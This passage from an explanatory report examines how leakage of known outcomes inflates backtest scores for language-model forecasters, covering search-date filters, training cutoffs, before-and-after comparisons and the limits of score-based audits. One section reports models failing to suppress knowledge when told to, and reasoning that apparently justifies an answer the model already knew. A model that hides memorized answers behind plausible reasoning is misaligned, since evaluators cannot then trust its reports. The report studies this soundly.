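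The average score wasn't close to zero even when the model read pages containing the answer. The median was 0.014, which corresponds to a forecast about 12 percentage points from the outcome, so the model usually used what it read. Large errors on some questions made the average much worse. El Lahib and colleagues suggest that a single snippet is easy to misread and that the weaker hints helped the model interpret the answer correctly.

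Tao and colleagues also measured date leakage, using evidence saved in advance for comparison. They repeated two searches for each of 60 questions from their set after the outcomes were known, with a filter for pages published before the forecast date. Gemini 3.8 Flash then forecast from the filtered results.

| Search results given to Gemini | Questions with the outcome all but stated | Brier score |
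|---|---|---|
| Saved before the event, from Tavily | 10% | 0.224 |
| Repeated afterwards, from Serper | 43% | 0.194 |
| Repeated afterwards, from Tavily | 60% | 0.137 |
| Repeated afterwards, from Exa | 92% | 0.080 |

The 10% for the saved results is mostly false alarms and facts that were already public. The repeated searches contained real leaks, such as final scores and company earnings. Exa's filter, for example, removed pages with a late date but let through the 61% of results that had no date.

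Tao and colleagues describe Gemini's scores of 0.137 with leaked Tavily results and 0.080 with leaked Exa results as far better than the market's. But the market's score of 0.176 covers all 144 questions, and they give no separate market score for the 60 questions behind Gemini's two scores. The two sets may be similar in difficulty, because Gemini scored 0.224 on the 60 questions with saved evidence and 0.218 on the 144. If the market also scored about 0.176 on the 60, Gemini beat it by roughly 0.04 with the Tavily results and 0.10 with the Exa results.

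With the Serper results, Gemini would still have been about 0.02 behind the market, although the search had all but stated the outcome of 43% of the questions. This is possible because

$$\text{gain in the backtest} = \text{honest gain} + \text{inflation}.$$

Without leakage, Gemini's gain over the crowd was about −0.05, so an inflation of 0.03 was too small to put it ahead. A backtest score worse than the crowd's therefore doesn't prove that the test was free of leakage. The inflation from Serper was probably larger than 0.03. On saved evidence for the full set of questions, Gemini scored 0.255 with Serper and 0.218 with Tavily, so its leak-free score with Serper on the 60 questions was probably worse than 0.224.

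### The claim of superhuman forecasting in 2024

One early claim that AI had overtaken human forecasters was based on a backtest. *LLMs Are Superhuman Forecasters*, a 2024 report by Phan, Khoja and colleagues at the Center for AI Safety and the University of California, Berkeley, used 177 questions with known outcomes to test a system that combined OpenAI's GPT-4o with a search tool. Danny Halawi, one of ForecastBench's creators, then ran an informal retest on fresh questions and reported on X that the result did not hold up.

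Critics suspected that later information had reached the system through GPT-4o's training and its searches. OpenAI gave October 2023 as the model's knowledge cutoff. Paleka and colleagues asked a version from August 2024 for the date of President Biden's 2023 meeting with Xi Jinping, and its answer was that there was no public record of a meeting. When they told the model that its cutoff was November 2023, it gave the correct date, 15 November. They don't treat this as proof that the model had information from after October, because newspapers were already discussing a November visit that month and the model could have guessed the day.

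Phan's team tried to prevent leaks from searches by discarding articles that obviously contained later information. Paleka and colleagues point out that such a filter misses some leaks. It can also make a system look better by removing an article that pointed towards the wrong outcome before its publisher updated it. A forecaster at the time would have had to deal with that misleading evidence.

The failed retest is good evidence that the system's advantage didn't extend to other questions. It doesn't establish that leakage caused the original result, because the new questions may have been harder or the first set may have suited the system by luck. Karger and colleagues' live results are stronger evidence against the general claim in the title. Superforecasters clearly beat all 17 models in that test, including GPT-4o, although Phan's full system wasn't entered.

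### Why copying leads to parity

Copying the market price gains nothing, but many systems start from the price and adjust it. Suppose the crowd forecast is $c$, the model's own forecast is $m$, and the final forecast moves a fraction $w$ of the way from the crowd's to the model's. The average gain over the crowd is then

$$2w\,E[(m-c)(y-c)] - w^2\,E[(m-c)^2].$$

The first average is positive if the model's forecasts tend to differ from the crowd's in the right direction. The second measures the size of the differences, and it counts against the model even when the direction is right. With a small $w$, both terms are small, so the final score is close to the crowd's whether the model is good or bad.

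Tao and colleagues tried this with the average forecast of their four models.

| Weight on the models, $w$ | Brier score | Gain over the market |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.219 | −0.043 |
| 0.5 | 0.189 | −0.013 |
| 0.2 | 0.179 | −0.003 |
| 0 | 0.176 | 0 |

With a weight of 0.2, the blend was almost as accurate as the market, although the models' own forecasts were much worse. The first two rows imply a typical disagreement of about 18 points and a first average slightly below zero. Using these values, the formula correctly predicts the −0.003 in the third row.

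Staying close to the crowd's forecasts limits gains in the same way. In the invented backtest of 100 questions, the model gained 0.15 with forecasts of 80% and 5% against the crowd's 20%. If it had moved only a fifth of the way from the crowd's forecasts to its own, it would have forecast 32% and 17% and gained 0.044. A model with leaked answers can therefore look like one without them if it stays near the crowd's forecasts.

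ForecastBench's organizers run their own models with and without the crowd's price, and Dominus compared the results. On the benchmark's 100-point scale, where higher is better and always answering 50% earns 50 points, the typical model scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. Submitting the price unchanged would have earned 70.9, so the models' adjustments made it less accurate on average.

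A forecaster can reach the same probability as the market independently, so close agreement doesn't prove copying. Using the price isn't unfair either, because the superforecasters also saw it, and one of them wrote that the current market price of 36% seemed about right. But a system that relies on the price will have trouble when the market is wrong. *Not So Fast*, published by Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' services, argues that an AI system anchored to market data will move whenever the market does.

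Copying can still produce a large gain through evidence leakage, if the copied price is from after the as-of date.

### Old prices and easy questions

Dominus used 3,175 ForecastBench questions to measure how much a model without leakage can gain from an out-of-date crowd price. The market price on the due date scored 0.077, better than the 0.084 for the price from ten days earlier. Someone who looked up the due-date price would have appeared to beat the older one by 0.008, almost half of the superforecasters' gain over the market. The benchmark measures the superforecasters against the due-date price, so an out-of-date price doesn't inflate their gain.

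A single market that reacts slowly to news can make a much larger difference. One of Tao and colleagues' questions was whether a new release would have a Metascore, an average of critics' reviews, above 90. Scores above 90 appeared online the day after the release, and all the models sharply raised their forecasts. The market stayed below 50%, and the answer was yes. The models' lead was legitimate because the reviews were already public, but someone looking only at the forecasting scores couldn't tell it from a leak.

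Easy questions can make any forecaster's score look impressive. The superforecasters' live score of 0.083 is almost the same as the 0.080 that Gemini achieved with Exa's leaked results, but the two sets of questions were very different. Half of ForecastBench's market questions have prices within five points of 0% or 100%, while Tao and colleagues excluded any question with a price below 10% or above 90%. The market scores about 0.077 on ForecastBench and 0.176 on ForecastGym.

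Gains over the market also depend on the questions, because forecasters do better against the market when its price is near 50%. For the average ForecastBench entrant, the gain over the market differs by 0.035 between the most certain and least certain prices, which is twice the superforecasters' gain. Among entrants that at least match the market, the difference is only 0.013. Dominus calculated that correcting for the mix of prices would change the superforecasters' result by 0.0006.

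### Bets that happened to win

Live tests rule out leakage, but luck can still affect the scores, especially when many questions depend on one event. A forecaster who wants to come first has a reason to gamble on such an event. Paleka and colleagues cite the winner of a 2022 forecasting contest, who admitted choosing answers to maximize the chance of winning rather than the chance that each answer was correct. They recommend testing forecasters over several separate periods with different as-of dates, so that one event, such as an election, can't decide all the results.

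Luck also matters when people notice only the best of many forecasters. Of the 527 ForecastBench entrants, 90 could plausibly have been as good as the market but no better. Dominus calculated that about two of those 90 would appear significantly better than the market by chance, and two did.

The same caution applies to trading profits. Hindustan Times reports that one of Preseen's developers turned $35 into $1.94 million on Kalshi in seven months, the sixth-best return in the site's history. Leaked outcomes cannot explain profits on live markets, so this is some evidence that AI systems can find information that market prices don't reflect. But the account got attention because it did so well. When Tao and colleagues simulated trading with their four models, none made a significant profit.

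### Questions that give away their answers

Some questions can be answered just from the fact that they appear in a backtest, like the one about Queen Elizabeth's hundredth birthday. Paleka and colleagues looked for others in a 2024 dataset by Halawi and colleagues, whose questions resolved between June 2023 and January 2024. For example, a question about whether Sudan would experience a civil war before 2036 could only have resolved by then if the answer was yes. At least 3.8% of the dataset had this problem, as did at least 10% of a 2025 dataset by another group.

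Even these small percentages of questions can have a large effect, because the crowd often thought the event unlikely. If the crowd gave each of these events a 20% chance, its squared error on each was 0.64. A model that worked out all the answers would gain 0.64 × 0.038, or 0.024, over the whole dataset. That is as large as the best live gains on ForecastBench. With 10% of questions affected, the gain would be 0.064. These figures are upper limits for a crowd forecast of 20%, because the model would have to infer that it was taking a backtest and use that fact to work out the answers.

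Questions written from later news reports can be even easier to exploit. Paleka and colleagues found that simple classification programs answered more than 80% of one such dataset correctly by using shortcuts in the questions. A program that was right 80% of the time and gave each answer an 80% probability would have a Brier score of 0.16.

News coverage also affects which questions get written. Suppose a company closes in early 2025. Before the closure, a forecaster could reasonably have been asked about its third-quarter revenue, and the correct answer would have been zero. Someone writing questions from later news would probably never think of that question, because journalists stop covering a company that no longer exists. The backtest would then contain fewer such surprises than a live test, and a model that predicted every company would survive would score too high.

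## Does a fall in accuracy after the training cutoff reveal leakage?

A suspicious score can be checked against the crowd's forecasts or with a *before-and-after comparison*, which compares the model's scores on questions that resolved before its training cutoff with its scores on questions that resolved afterwards. If the model does much worse on the later questions, it may have memorized the answers to the earlier ones during training.

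### The argument and its premises

The argument has three premises:

1. The model may have learned outcomes from before the cutoff and used them in its forecasts.
2. It cannot have learned outcomes from after the cutoff.
3. Without those memories, it would have scored equally well on both groups of questions.

If all three are true, a fall in accuracy at the cutoff must come from memory.

Stock prices illustrate the first two. *Look-Ahead-Bench* (2026) summarizes tests by Lopez-Lira and colleagues of how well GPT-4o recalled closing values of the S&P 500 share index. The model's errors were below 1% for dates in its training period and far larger for later dates.

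However, memory only improves a score if it helps with the task. *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026) tested a system based on GPT-4.1 that proposed research questions in astronomy from several as-of dates. The share that counted as answered was 14.7% for dates inside the model's training period and 16.0% for dates after it, a difference well within chance (p = 0.82). The study's explanation is that the system's success never depended on details it could have memorized.

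The third premise is the hardest to establish. Let $B$ be the Brier score a researcher measures, $H$ the score that honest forecasts would have earned, and $I$ the inflation on the earlier questions. Then $B_{\text{before}} = H_{\text{before}} - I$, while $B_{\text{after}} = H_{\text{after}}$. Subtracting gives

$$B_{\text{after}} - B_{\text{before}} = I + (H_{\text{after}} - H_{\text{before}}).$$

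The researcher can observe only the fall in accuracy between the two periods. This fall equals the inflation from leakage if the scores without leakage would have been the same in both periods. That requires the two groups of questions to have similar subjects, base rates and forecasting horizons, and the model's legitimate knowledge to be equally useful for both.

Search tools also complicate the comparison because they can leak answers on either side of the cutoff. *WorldReasoner* (2026) therefore tests models without search or other tools before and after the cutoff, so any advantage on earlier questions must come from the model's own knowledge or its ability to generalize. Performance fell after the cutoff, and models with recent cutoffs looked artificially strong when the benchmark included questions already under way during their training.

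### A fall without an advantage from memory

Comparing accuracy before and after the cutoff can be badly misleading when the questions also change in difficulty, as a test on company earnings shows. *FinCutBench* (Li, Wan and colleagues, 2026) first measured when several models' knowledge of financial facts ran out. It then tested the models on quarterly earnings per share at 50 US companies, using results published before and after that point.

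When asked to recall the figures, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol came close to the right answer 87% of the time for the earlier results and 31% for the later ones. In a separate test, it forecast the same figures from financial reports available before each quarter began, and its average error rose from 0.14% of the company's share price for the earlier results to 0.30% for the later ones.

The later quarters were apparently harder to forecast. On the same questions, the error of Qwen2.5-72B, an older model, rose slightly more than Sol's, and simple formulas based on past earnings also did worse. Sol's excellent recall gave it no significant advantage over the older model in the earlier quarters. Without these comparisons, a researcher could easily conclude that memory had helped Sol with those quarters.

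### Asking a model to forget

*Simulated Ignorance Fails* (Li et al., January 2026) used a before-and-after comparison to test whether models can ignore what they know when told to. Nine models answered resolved yes-or-no questions from Metaculus tournaments held between 2023 and 2025. Of these questions, 201 were supposed to have resolved before April 2024, the earliest training cutoff among the models, and the other 276 after January 2025, the latest cutoff. Each model answered with and without an instruction to use only knowledge from before 1 January 2023, a date earlier than every resolution. The researchers ran each question three times and averaged the forecasts.

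The instruction worsened the models' scores on the earlier questions, which closed 48% of the gap between those scores and their scores on the later ones. With the instruction, three models trained specifically for reasoning still scored 0.086 better on the earlier questions than on the later ones, and the six others scored 0.064 better.

The 48% is easier to interpret because the questions were the same with and without the instruction. Knowledge from after 2022 had probably been helping the models, although such an instruction could also make a model more cautious. The remaining 52% comes from comparing different questions, so it could partly reflect differences in difficulty.

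The fixed date makes such a difference likely. A model that followed the instruction perfectly would forecast the earlier questions at most 15 months ahead and the later ones at least two years ahead. Events further away are usually harder to predict, so even this model could show a gap, and the 52% doesn't measure failed forgetting alone.

The instruction closed 91% of the gap for business questions but only 33% for politics and geopolitics, where a gap of 0.111 remained. Li and colleagues suggest that models' knowledge of heavily reported events, such as elections, is harder to suppress.

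The larger gap for reasoning models is weaker evidence about the effect of reasoning training. There were only three reasoning models, and all had cutoffs of September 2024 or later, compared with only two of the other six models. Training data with a later cutoff can include more articles that look back on events of 2023, so the later cutoffs could explain the difference.

### Clean reasoning and inflated scores

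Li and colleagues also asked the models to reason step by step. When the prompt didn't tell the models to ignore later events, reasoning made forecasts worse on the earlier questions and better on the later ones. They suggest that a model answering directly can retrieve a memorized outcome, and that writing out an argument interrupts the retrieval. These opposite effects are useful evidence of memorization, because a difference in difficulty alone wouldn't explain them.

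With the instruction in place, the written reasoning almost never mentioned later facts, yet the gap persisted. GPT-4o did most of the checking for violations of the date limit. Human reviewers examined 36 of the written arguments and agreed with GPT-4o on 94% of them, so missed violations are unlikely to be the only reason so few were found.

Some violations were obvious. When asked whether any new country would join NATO in 2023, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a probability of 100% and cited the Turkish and Hungarian parliaments' ratifications. Gemini 2.5 Pro's answer on a lasting ceasefire between Russia and Ukraine by January 2024 is harder to judge. Its reasoning was that such ceasefires are rare, and it moved from a rough starting point of 10–20% to a final forecast of 4%. The outcome was "no". Li and colleagues regard this kind of reasoning as a likely justification for an answer already in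 the model's training data, but a careful forecaster in January 2023 could also have given 4%. Individual examples can't establish leakage, so the case depends on the average scores and on whether the two groups of questions were equally hard.

### Did people find the later questions harder?

To check whether the two groups of questions differed in difficulty, Li and colleagues looked at the Metaculus community's forecasts from the first two weeks of each question. The community scored 0.232 on the earlier group and 0.243 on the later one, a difference of only 0.011. The models averaged 0.11 and 0.24 on the same groups.

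This makes a large change in difficulty less likely, but the human scores are only a rough measure of difficulty. The community's early forecasts were barely better than always answering 50%, so their scores might not show a real difference between the groups. People also made these forecasts soon after each question opened, so they don't test the effect of the unequal horizons from January 2023.

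The paper has some inconsistencies too:

- It gives the number of questions as 477 in one place and 470 in another. The two groups add up to 477.
- It dates DeepSeek-V3.2's cutoff to December 2024 in its list of models and to January 2025 in a later check.
- It presents the models' 0.11 as a score with the instruction. That would make the gap 0.13, which doesn't fit the reported 0.086 and 0.064, so 0.11 is probably the score without it.
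- Questions from late 2024 should belong to neither group, but one of its examples from the later group asks about a ceasefire between Israel and Lebanon by 1 January 2025.

The last of these could make the measured gap too small. If other late-2024 questions were in the later group, models with January 2025 cutoffs may have had some of the answers in their training data.

### One set of questions, two cutoffs

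A better check on difficulty is to give the same questions to models with different cutoffs. Li and colleagues did this with questions from the last quarter of 2024, which came after GPT-5.1's cutoff but mostly or entirely before DeepSeek-V3.2's.

| Brier score | GPT-5.1 | DeepSeek-V3.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Stated training cutoff | September 2024 | December 2024 or January 2025 |
| Questions from October to December 2024 | 0.204 | 0.136 |
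| Questions after both cutoffs | 0.21 | 0.23 |

Question difficulty can't explain DeepSeek's lead of 0.068 in late 2024, because both models answered the same questions. Greater general ability can't explain it either, because DeepSeek was slightly worse on questions whose answers neither model could have known. Each model's quarterly scores worsened sharply around its own cutoff, by about 0.13 for GPT-5.1 and 0.17 for DeepSeek. If the world had become less predictable, both models should have got worse at the same time.

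The comparison involves only two models and has no margin of error. Still, it is good evidence that DeepSeek benefited from something in its later training data.

This result doesn't show whether DeepSeek remembered the outcomes or only knew the news from the months between the two cutoffs, which can help almost as much, as in the New York mayoral race. On the Israel–Lebanon question, for example, Gemini 2.5 Pro cited a report from 25 November 2024 that a 60-day deal was close, and gave a ceasefire a 45% chance. The report may have come from its training or from the text of the question.

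Li and colleagues argue that the check accounts for this, because the questions resolved one to three months from each model's cutoff. But GPT-5.1's training data ended before the questions resolved, while DeepSeek's ended after, so DeepSeek could have learned both the outcomes and the news leading up to them.

If the as-of date is January 2023, as in the instruction, both kinds of knowledge are date leakage. If it is 1 December 2024, the model is allowed to use news from October and November, so part of DeepSeek's lead might not come from leakage.

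### Why the cutoff is uncertain

All these comparisons depend on knowing when a model's knowledge ends. Paleka and colleagues point out that developers publish cutoffs to tell users when answers may become unreliable, not as a guarantee for forecasting tests. A stated date may cover only pretraining, the main stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text. Developers then train the model further, for example on people's preferences between possible answers, and this data can contain small amounts of information from after the stated date.

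Even a single stage of training doesn't have one clear end date. *Dated Data* (2024) found that a model's knowledge of a particular source can end at a very different time from the model's stated cutoff. One cause is that developers fail to remove duplicate documents from the training data. Another is that new collections from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, contain a lot of old material.

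Researchers can estimate a model's training cutoff by testing what the model knows. Li, Wan and colleagues asked 200 multiple-choice questions about financial facts for each month and looked for the first month in which accuracy dropped to a lower level and stayed there. *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025) used 1,713 questions about news events from 2021 to 2025 and an algorithm that finds sudden changes in the scores.

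| Model | Developer's stated cutoff | Estimated from the model's answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16 February 2026 | June 2026 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 30 April 2026 | June 2026 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | February 2025 (reliable knowledge), July 2025 (all training data) | February 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | Falls in February 2023 and December 2024 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | January 2025 | Falls in March and June 2024 |
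| GPT-OSS-120B | July 2024 | September 2023 |

The first two rows and the Haiku row come from Li, Wan and colleagues, and the other three come from Pęzik and colleagues. Stated cutoffs can be wrong in either direction. Sol and Astra's knowledge of the months after their stated cutoffs was better than those dates suggest, while GPT-OSS-120B's knowledge was already poor ten months before its stated cutoff. Asking a model for its cutoff doesn't help much, since GPT-OSS-120B gave its own as September 2021.

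A training cutoff estimated from a model's answers can also be too early. Claude Sonnet 4 declined to answer 95% of questions about events after December 2024, but a model may decline to discuss something it knows. For Haiku 4.5, the measured date matches the end of the model's reliable knowledge, but its training data runs for five more months. A knowledge test may miss the few articles that reveal an outcome.

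Paleka and colleagues conclude that the only strict upper limit on how recent a model's training data can be is its release date, because a model can't be trained on data created after its release. Li, Wan and colleagues report that OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra EU AI Act Public Summary of Training Content* gives 6 August 2026 as the latest collection date for some of the data. That is more than three months after Astra's stated cutoff and four weeks before its release. Data collected in August can describe much older events, so this date doesn't prove that Astra's training data covers events from that summer, but researchers can't safely assume that it doesn't.

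The release date is a firm limit only if the model stays the same. Anyone can keep an unchanged copy of an open-weight model, but users who reach a model through a company's servers depend on the company not to alter it. Paleka and colleagues say that the vast majority of providers release changes as new versions. The European Commission's *General FAQ* on training summaries allows for changes without a new version, and requires developers to update the summary when further training makes it out of date.

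Developers can also add newer information through a model's standing instructions, without any training. Paleka and colleagues cite a reported set of these instructions for Anthropic's Claude app that mentioned Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2025, although the model's knowledge ended in November 2024. A researcher needs to check the instructions as well as the model version.

### How a wrong date hides the fall

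A misplaced cutoff puts some questions in the wrong group. Suppose the two groups are equally hard and memory improves the score by $I$ on each question whose outcome the model learned. Let $b$ be the share of the "before" group that it never learned, and $a$ the share of the "after" group that it did. The average scores are then $H - (1-b)I$ and $H - aI$, so

$$\text{measured gap} = (1 - a - b)\,I.$$

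Both kinds of mistake make the gap smaller. Suppose a researcher accepts Sol's stated cutoff and uses questions that resolved from March to August 2026 as the "after" group. If Sol learned the outcomes up to the end of May, half of that group is contaminated. Leakage that inflates accuracy by 0.10 would then produce a gap of only 0.05.

A cutoff that is too late has the same effect. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* tested nine models, including GPT-OSS-120B, and its "before" group of questions ran from January 2023 to March 2024. If those questions were evenly spread, nearly half of them resolved after September 2023, a period for which GPT-OSS-120B's knowledge is much weaker. Its accuracy gap could therefore be small even if it used all the knowledge it had.

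Models often have no single correct training cutoff date. Claude Haiku 5.5's accuracy on financial facts began to decline in October 2025 and leveled off in June 2026. If leakage had improved the Brier score by 0.10 and that advantage faded evenly over those eight months, the score would worsen by only 0.0125 a month.

Such a small change is hard to distinguish from chance variation. If a calibrated forecaster says 80% or 20% on every question, the squared error is 0.04 four times out of five and 0.64 otherwise, with a standard deviation of 0.24. With 25 questions a month, the monthly average has a standard error of 0.048, almost four times the monthly change. A researcher would have to combine many months on each side of the cutoff to see the fall, but over longer periods, more of the other factors that affect accuracy can change too.

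### What a buffer costs

Paleka and colleagues recommend leaving out questions that resolve within a few months after the stated cutoff. This buffer reduces the number of contaminated questions in the "after" group, but it also leaves less time for testing. The table shows the effect for a researcher who tests GPT-6 Astra at the start of October 2026, assuming 25 suitable questions a month and the same standard deviation of 0.24.

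| "After" group begins | Time available | Questions | Standard error of the average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the stated cutoff, 30 April | 5 months | 125 | 0.021 |
| After a two-month buffer, 30 June | 3 months | 75 | 0.028 |
| At the release date, 3 September | 4 weeks | About 23 | 0.050 |

Starting the "after" group at the release date protects best against leakage, but with so few questions an inflation of 0.10 would be only two standard errors, even ignoring uncertainty in the "before" group. If the as-of dates must also fall after release, no forecast can be made more than four weeks ahead. Success at such short range may be weak evidence of how well a model can forecast events a year away.

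Waiting longer provides more questions, but the model may be out of date by the time they are available. A buffer also moves the two groups of questions further apart in time. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* separates them by the nine months between the earliest and latest model cutoffs. This gap protects the comparison from small errors in the dates, but it also allows more time for the world to change and for the models' legitimate knowledge to become outdated.

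The problem is getting worse because developers are releasing models sooner after their training cutoffs and replacing them faster. Paleka and colleagues warn that if companies start updating their models' knowledge continuously, there may be no period left for a backtest without leakage.

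## Why can a clean model fail the before-and-after comparison and a leaked one pass?

The before-and-after comparison assumes that, without leakage, a model would score equally well on both groups of questions. If the earlier questions are easier to forecast, a clean model can score better on them and appear to have leaked. If they are harder, a leaked model's memory of the outcomes may only raise its score on them to the level of its score on the later questions, so the model appears clean.

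### Knowledge that goes stale

*Recency* is legitimate knowledge that is richest for the period around a model's training cutoff and becomes less useful further from it. Suppose a model's training data ends in December 2025, and a researcher asks it to forecast whether a central bank will cut interest rates at its late January and late July 2026 meetings. Neither decision can be in the training data. For the January meeting, however, the data includes the current interest rate, recent inflation figures and statements the bank's officials made a few weeks earlier. By July this information is seven months old, and the bank may have changed course. The model will probably forecast the January decision better, even without leakage.

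Measuring the model's gain over the crowd doesn't remove this effect. Traders can follow the news until the day they trade, but the model's knowledge stops at its cutoff, so the model tends to fall further behind the crowd as time passes.

Recency is hard to separate from leakage because both depend on the model's cutoff. Outdated knowledge could therefore explain part of the fall that Li and colleagues found around each model's cutoff in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, although it should cause a gradual decline rather than a sudden one.

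### Five models that should have passed

Zhang and Stadie tested whether the comparison signals leakage when there is none. They took 1,646 resolved questions from ForecastBench's archive, each with a crowd forecast from before the resolution date, and asked five flagship models from four companies for probabilities. For each model, they kept only the questions that resolved at least 30 days after its stated training cutoff, which left 332 to 767 questions per model. They then split each model's questions at the median resolution date and compared its gain over the crowd in the two halves. Both halves come after the cutoff, so the model should not have memorized outcomes in either.

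Four of the five models did significantly better on the earlier half, by 0.044 to 0.061, which is two to three times the best live gain over the market on ForecastBench. An auditor who used the standard comparison would have concluded that all four had leaked.

The exception was MiniMax-M3, whose gap of 0.017 could easily be due to chance. It had the latest cutoff, so its questions covered the shortest period. In an appendix, Zhang and Stadie repeated the test with the same period for every model. They used only questions that resolved on or after 2 March 2026 and split them at 14 May, with about 335 on each side.

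| Model | Stated cutoff | Gap in the shared period | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 30 September 2024 | 0.001 | −0.053 to 0.042 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 31 January 2025 | 0.005 | −0.055 to 0.047 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 30 April 2025 | 0.015 | −0.025 to 0.058 |
| GPT-5.5 | 1 December 2025 | 0.008 | −0.034 to 0.049 |
| MiniMax-M3 | 31 January 2026 | 0.017 | −0.020 to 0.047 |

None of the gaps is statistically significant. GPT-5.5's gap, the largest in the original test, shrank from 0.061 to 0.008. Zhang and Stadie conclude that the size of the gap depends on the length of the test period, not on the model. A longer period puts more time between the early questions, when the model's knowledge is fresh, and the late ones, when it is stale.

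### Is recency the whole explanation?

The test is strong evidence that a gap of 0.05 doesn't prove a model has memorized outcomes, but weaker evidence that recency alone caused the gaps.

MiniMax-M3 doesn't fit that explanation well. The shared period begins one month after its cutoff, just as GPT-5.5's original period began one month after its own, so if fresh knowledge gave GPT-5.5 an advantage of 0.06, MiniMax-M3 might be expected to gain a similar amount. Its gap is the largest in the table, as expected if recency helps, but it is still small. The intervals are wide enough to allow a real gap of 0.04 for every model, so the data can't settle the matter. Alternatively, the questions dropped from GPT-5.5's set, which resolved in January and February 2026, may have suited language models better than they suited the crowd.

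The stated cutoffs could also be wrong. Zhang and Stadie argue that a model with later training data than its developer states would have kept its gap in the shared period. This holds only if the data runs past 2 March 2026. If GPT-5.5's data ran to the end of February, dropping the January and February questions would have removed both the leaked outcomes and the gap. Paleka and colleagues warn that a model's knowledge can extend a few months past its stated cutoff, so a 30-day margin is thin.

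Evidence leakage is also possible, because Zhang and Stadie required only that the crowd forecast come before the resolution date. If that forecast also came before the model's cutoff, the model may have known news that the traders did not. This would mostly affect the earlier half, where the questions resolved soonest after the cutoff.

None of these possibilities rescues the standard comparison, because an auditor looking at the same gaps could not tell which of them was responsible.

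### Why scores alone cannot measure the inflation

Zhang and Stadie also prove that the problem is general. Under their theorem, a researcher who has every forecast, outcome and date in a backtest, as well as the crowd forecasts, can conclude only that the inflation is at least zero and at most one minus the average Brier score before the cutoff.

In the proof, as before, $B_{\text{before}}$ is the measured Brier score on the earlier questions, $H_{\text{before}}$ is the score honest forecasts would have received, and $I$ is the inflation.

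1. The researcher can calculate $B_{\text{before}}$ from the records but not $H_{\text{before}}$, because nobody made the honest forecasts.
2. By definition, $I = H_{\text{before}} - B_{\text{before}}$.
3. Assume that leakage does not make the average score worse, so $I$ is at least 0. No Brier score can exceed 1, so $H_{\text{before}}$ is at most 1. Together these give

$$0 \le I \le 1 - B_{\text{before}}.$$

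4. Every value in this range is possible. Choose any fraction $t$ between 0 and 1, and suppose that the honest score was $B_{\text{before}} + t(1 - B_{\text{before}})$. This lies between $B_{\text{before}}$ and 1, so it is a possible Brier score, and it makes the inflation $t(1 - B_{\text{before}})$. As $t$ goes from 0 to 1, the inflation takes every value in the range, while the recorded forecasts, outcomes and dates stay the same.

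The same records fit every value in the range, so no calculation based on them can determine which value is correct. Collecting more questions makes $B_{\text{before}}$ more precise but doesn't narrow the range.

The researcher can't learn anything about $H_{\text{before}}$ from questions after the cutoff either, without assuming how it relates to honest accuracy on those later questions. The measured score on the later questions is the honest score, but the theorem allows honest accuracy to change over time in any way.

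A backtest Brier score of 0.10 is therefore compatible with any inflation from 0 to 0.90. At 0, the model is an excellent forecaster that gained nothing from leakage. At 0.90, its forecasts without leakage would have been completely confident and wrong every time. Nothing in the backtest rules out this second case, which is implausible only because of what people know about forecasters in general.

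Even the lower limit depends on the assumption that leakage does no harm on average. Later information can mislead, for instance if a model remembers polls that favoured the eventual loser. Without that assumption, the honest score could be anywhere from 0 to 1, so for a measured score of 0.10 the inflation could be anywhere from −0.10 to 0.90.

In the following four cases, the honest score after the cutoff is always 0.20.

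| Case | Honest score before | Inflation | Measured before | Measured after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean model, fresher knowledge on early questions | 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Leaked model, equally hard questions | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Clean model, equally hard questions | 0.20 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Leaked model, harder early questions | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The top two models have identical measured scores, and so do the bottom two. An auditor who judges leakage by whether the score falls will wrongly conclude that the first model has leakage and the last does not.

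### Narrowing the range with an assumption

The range becomes useful once the researcher can put a limit on how good the honest forecasts could have been. Suppose the model scored 0.10 and the crowd scored 0.18 on the same questions. If honest forecasts could not have beaten the crowd, $H_{\text{before}}$ is at least 0.18 and the inflation is at least 0.08.

A less strict version allows the honest forecasts some advantage. Let $C$ be the crowd's Brier score and $g$ the largest gain over the crowd that the model could honestly have achieved. Then

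$$I \ge C - B_{\text{before}} - g.$$

The table applies different assumptions to the same backtest.

| Assumption about the honest forecasts | Honest Brier score | Inflation |
|---|---|---|
| None, except that leakage doesn't hurt | 0.10 to 1 | 0 to 0.90 |
| At most 0.02 better than the crowd | 0.16 to 1 | 0.06 to 0.90 |
| No better than the crowd | 0.18 to 1 | 0.08 to 0.90 |
| No better than the crowd and no worse than always answering 50% | 0.18 to 0.25 | 0.08 to 0.15 |
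| As good as the crowd | 0.18 | 0.08 |

These limits apply to expected scores. On a small set of questions, a clean model could beat the crowd by 0.08 through luck, so the researcher also has to allow for sampling error.

It is reasonable to assume that an ordinary model that can't see the market price can't beat the crowd without leakage. In Tao and colleagues' live test in September 2026, all four such models finished at least 0.04 behind the market. The assumption would be too strict for a specialized system like Cassi AI's, which has gained 0.022 over the market on live questions, so $g$ should be at least 0.02 for systems of that kind.

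The assumption also needs a crowd price from the as-of date and from an active market.

If a developer claims that a new system forecasts better than the crowd, a critic who assumes that this is impossible is reasoning in a circle. The value of $g$ therefore has to come from outside the backtest, for example from live results for a similar system.

In one of their diagnostic tests, Zhang and Stadie make a much stronger assumption, that the crowd forecast is the honest forecast on every question. They consider this appropriate when the model has no legitimate advantage over public information. The assumption gives an exact figure for the inflation, as in the last row of the table, but it is wrong whenever the model's honest forecasts would be worse than the crowd's. If the honest forecasts had scored 0.04 worse than the market, like those of Tao and colleagues' best model, the inflation in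 this example would be 0.12, not 0.08.

The upper limit of 0.25 is also not strict, because an overconfident model can do worse than someone who always answers 50%. Qwen2.5 7B, a small open-weight model, scored 0.264 on one group of questions in the Polymarket study described below.

Besides assumptions about the crowd, comparisons with other models can add information. They can sometimes measure the inflation itself, but they require their own assumptions.

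### How the question mix can hide memory

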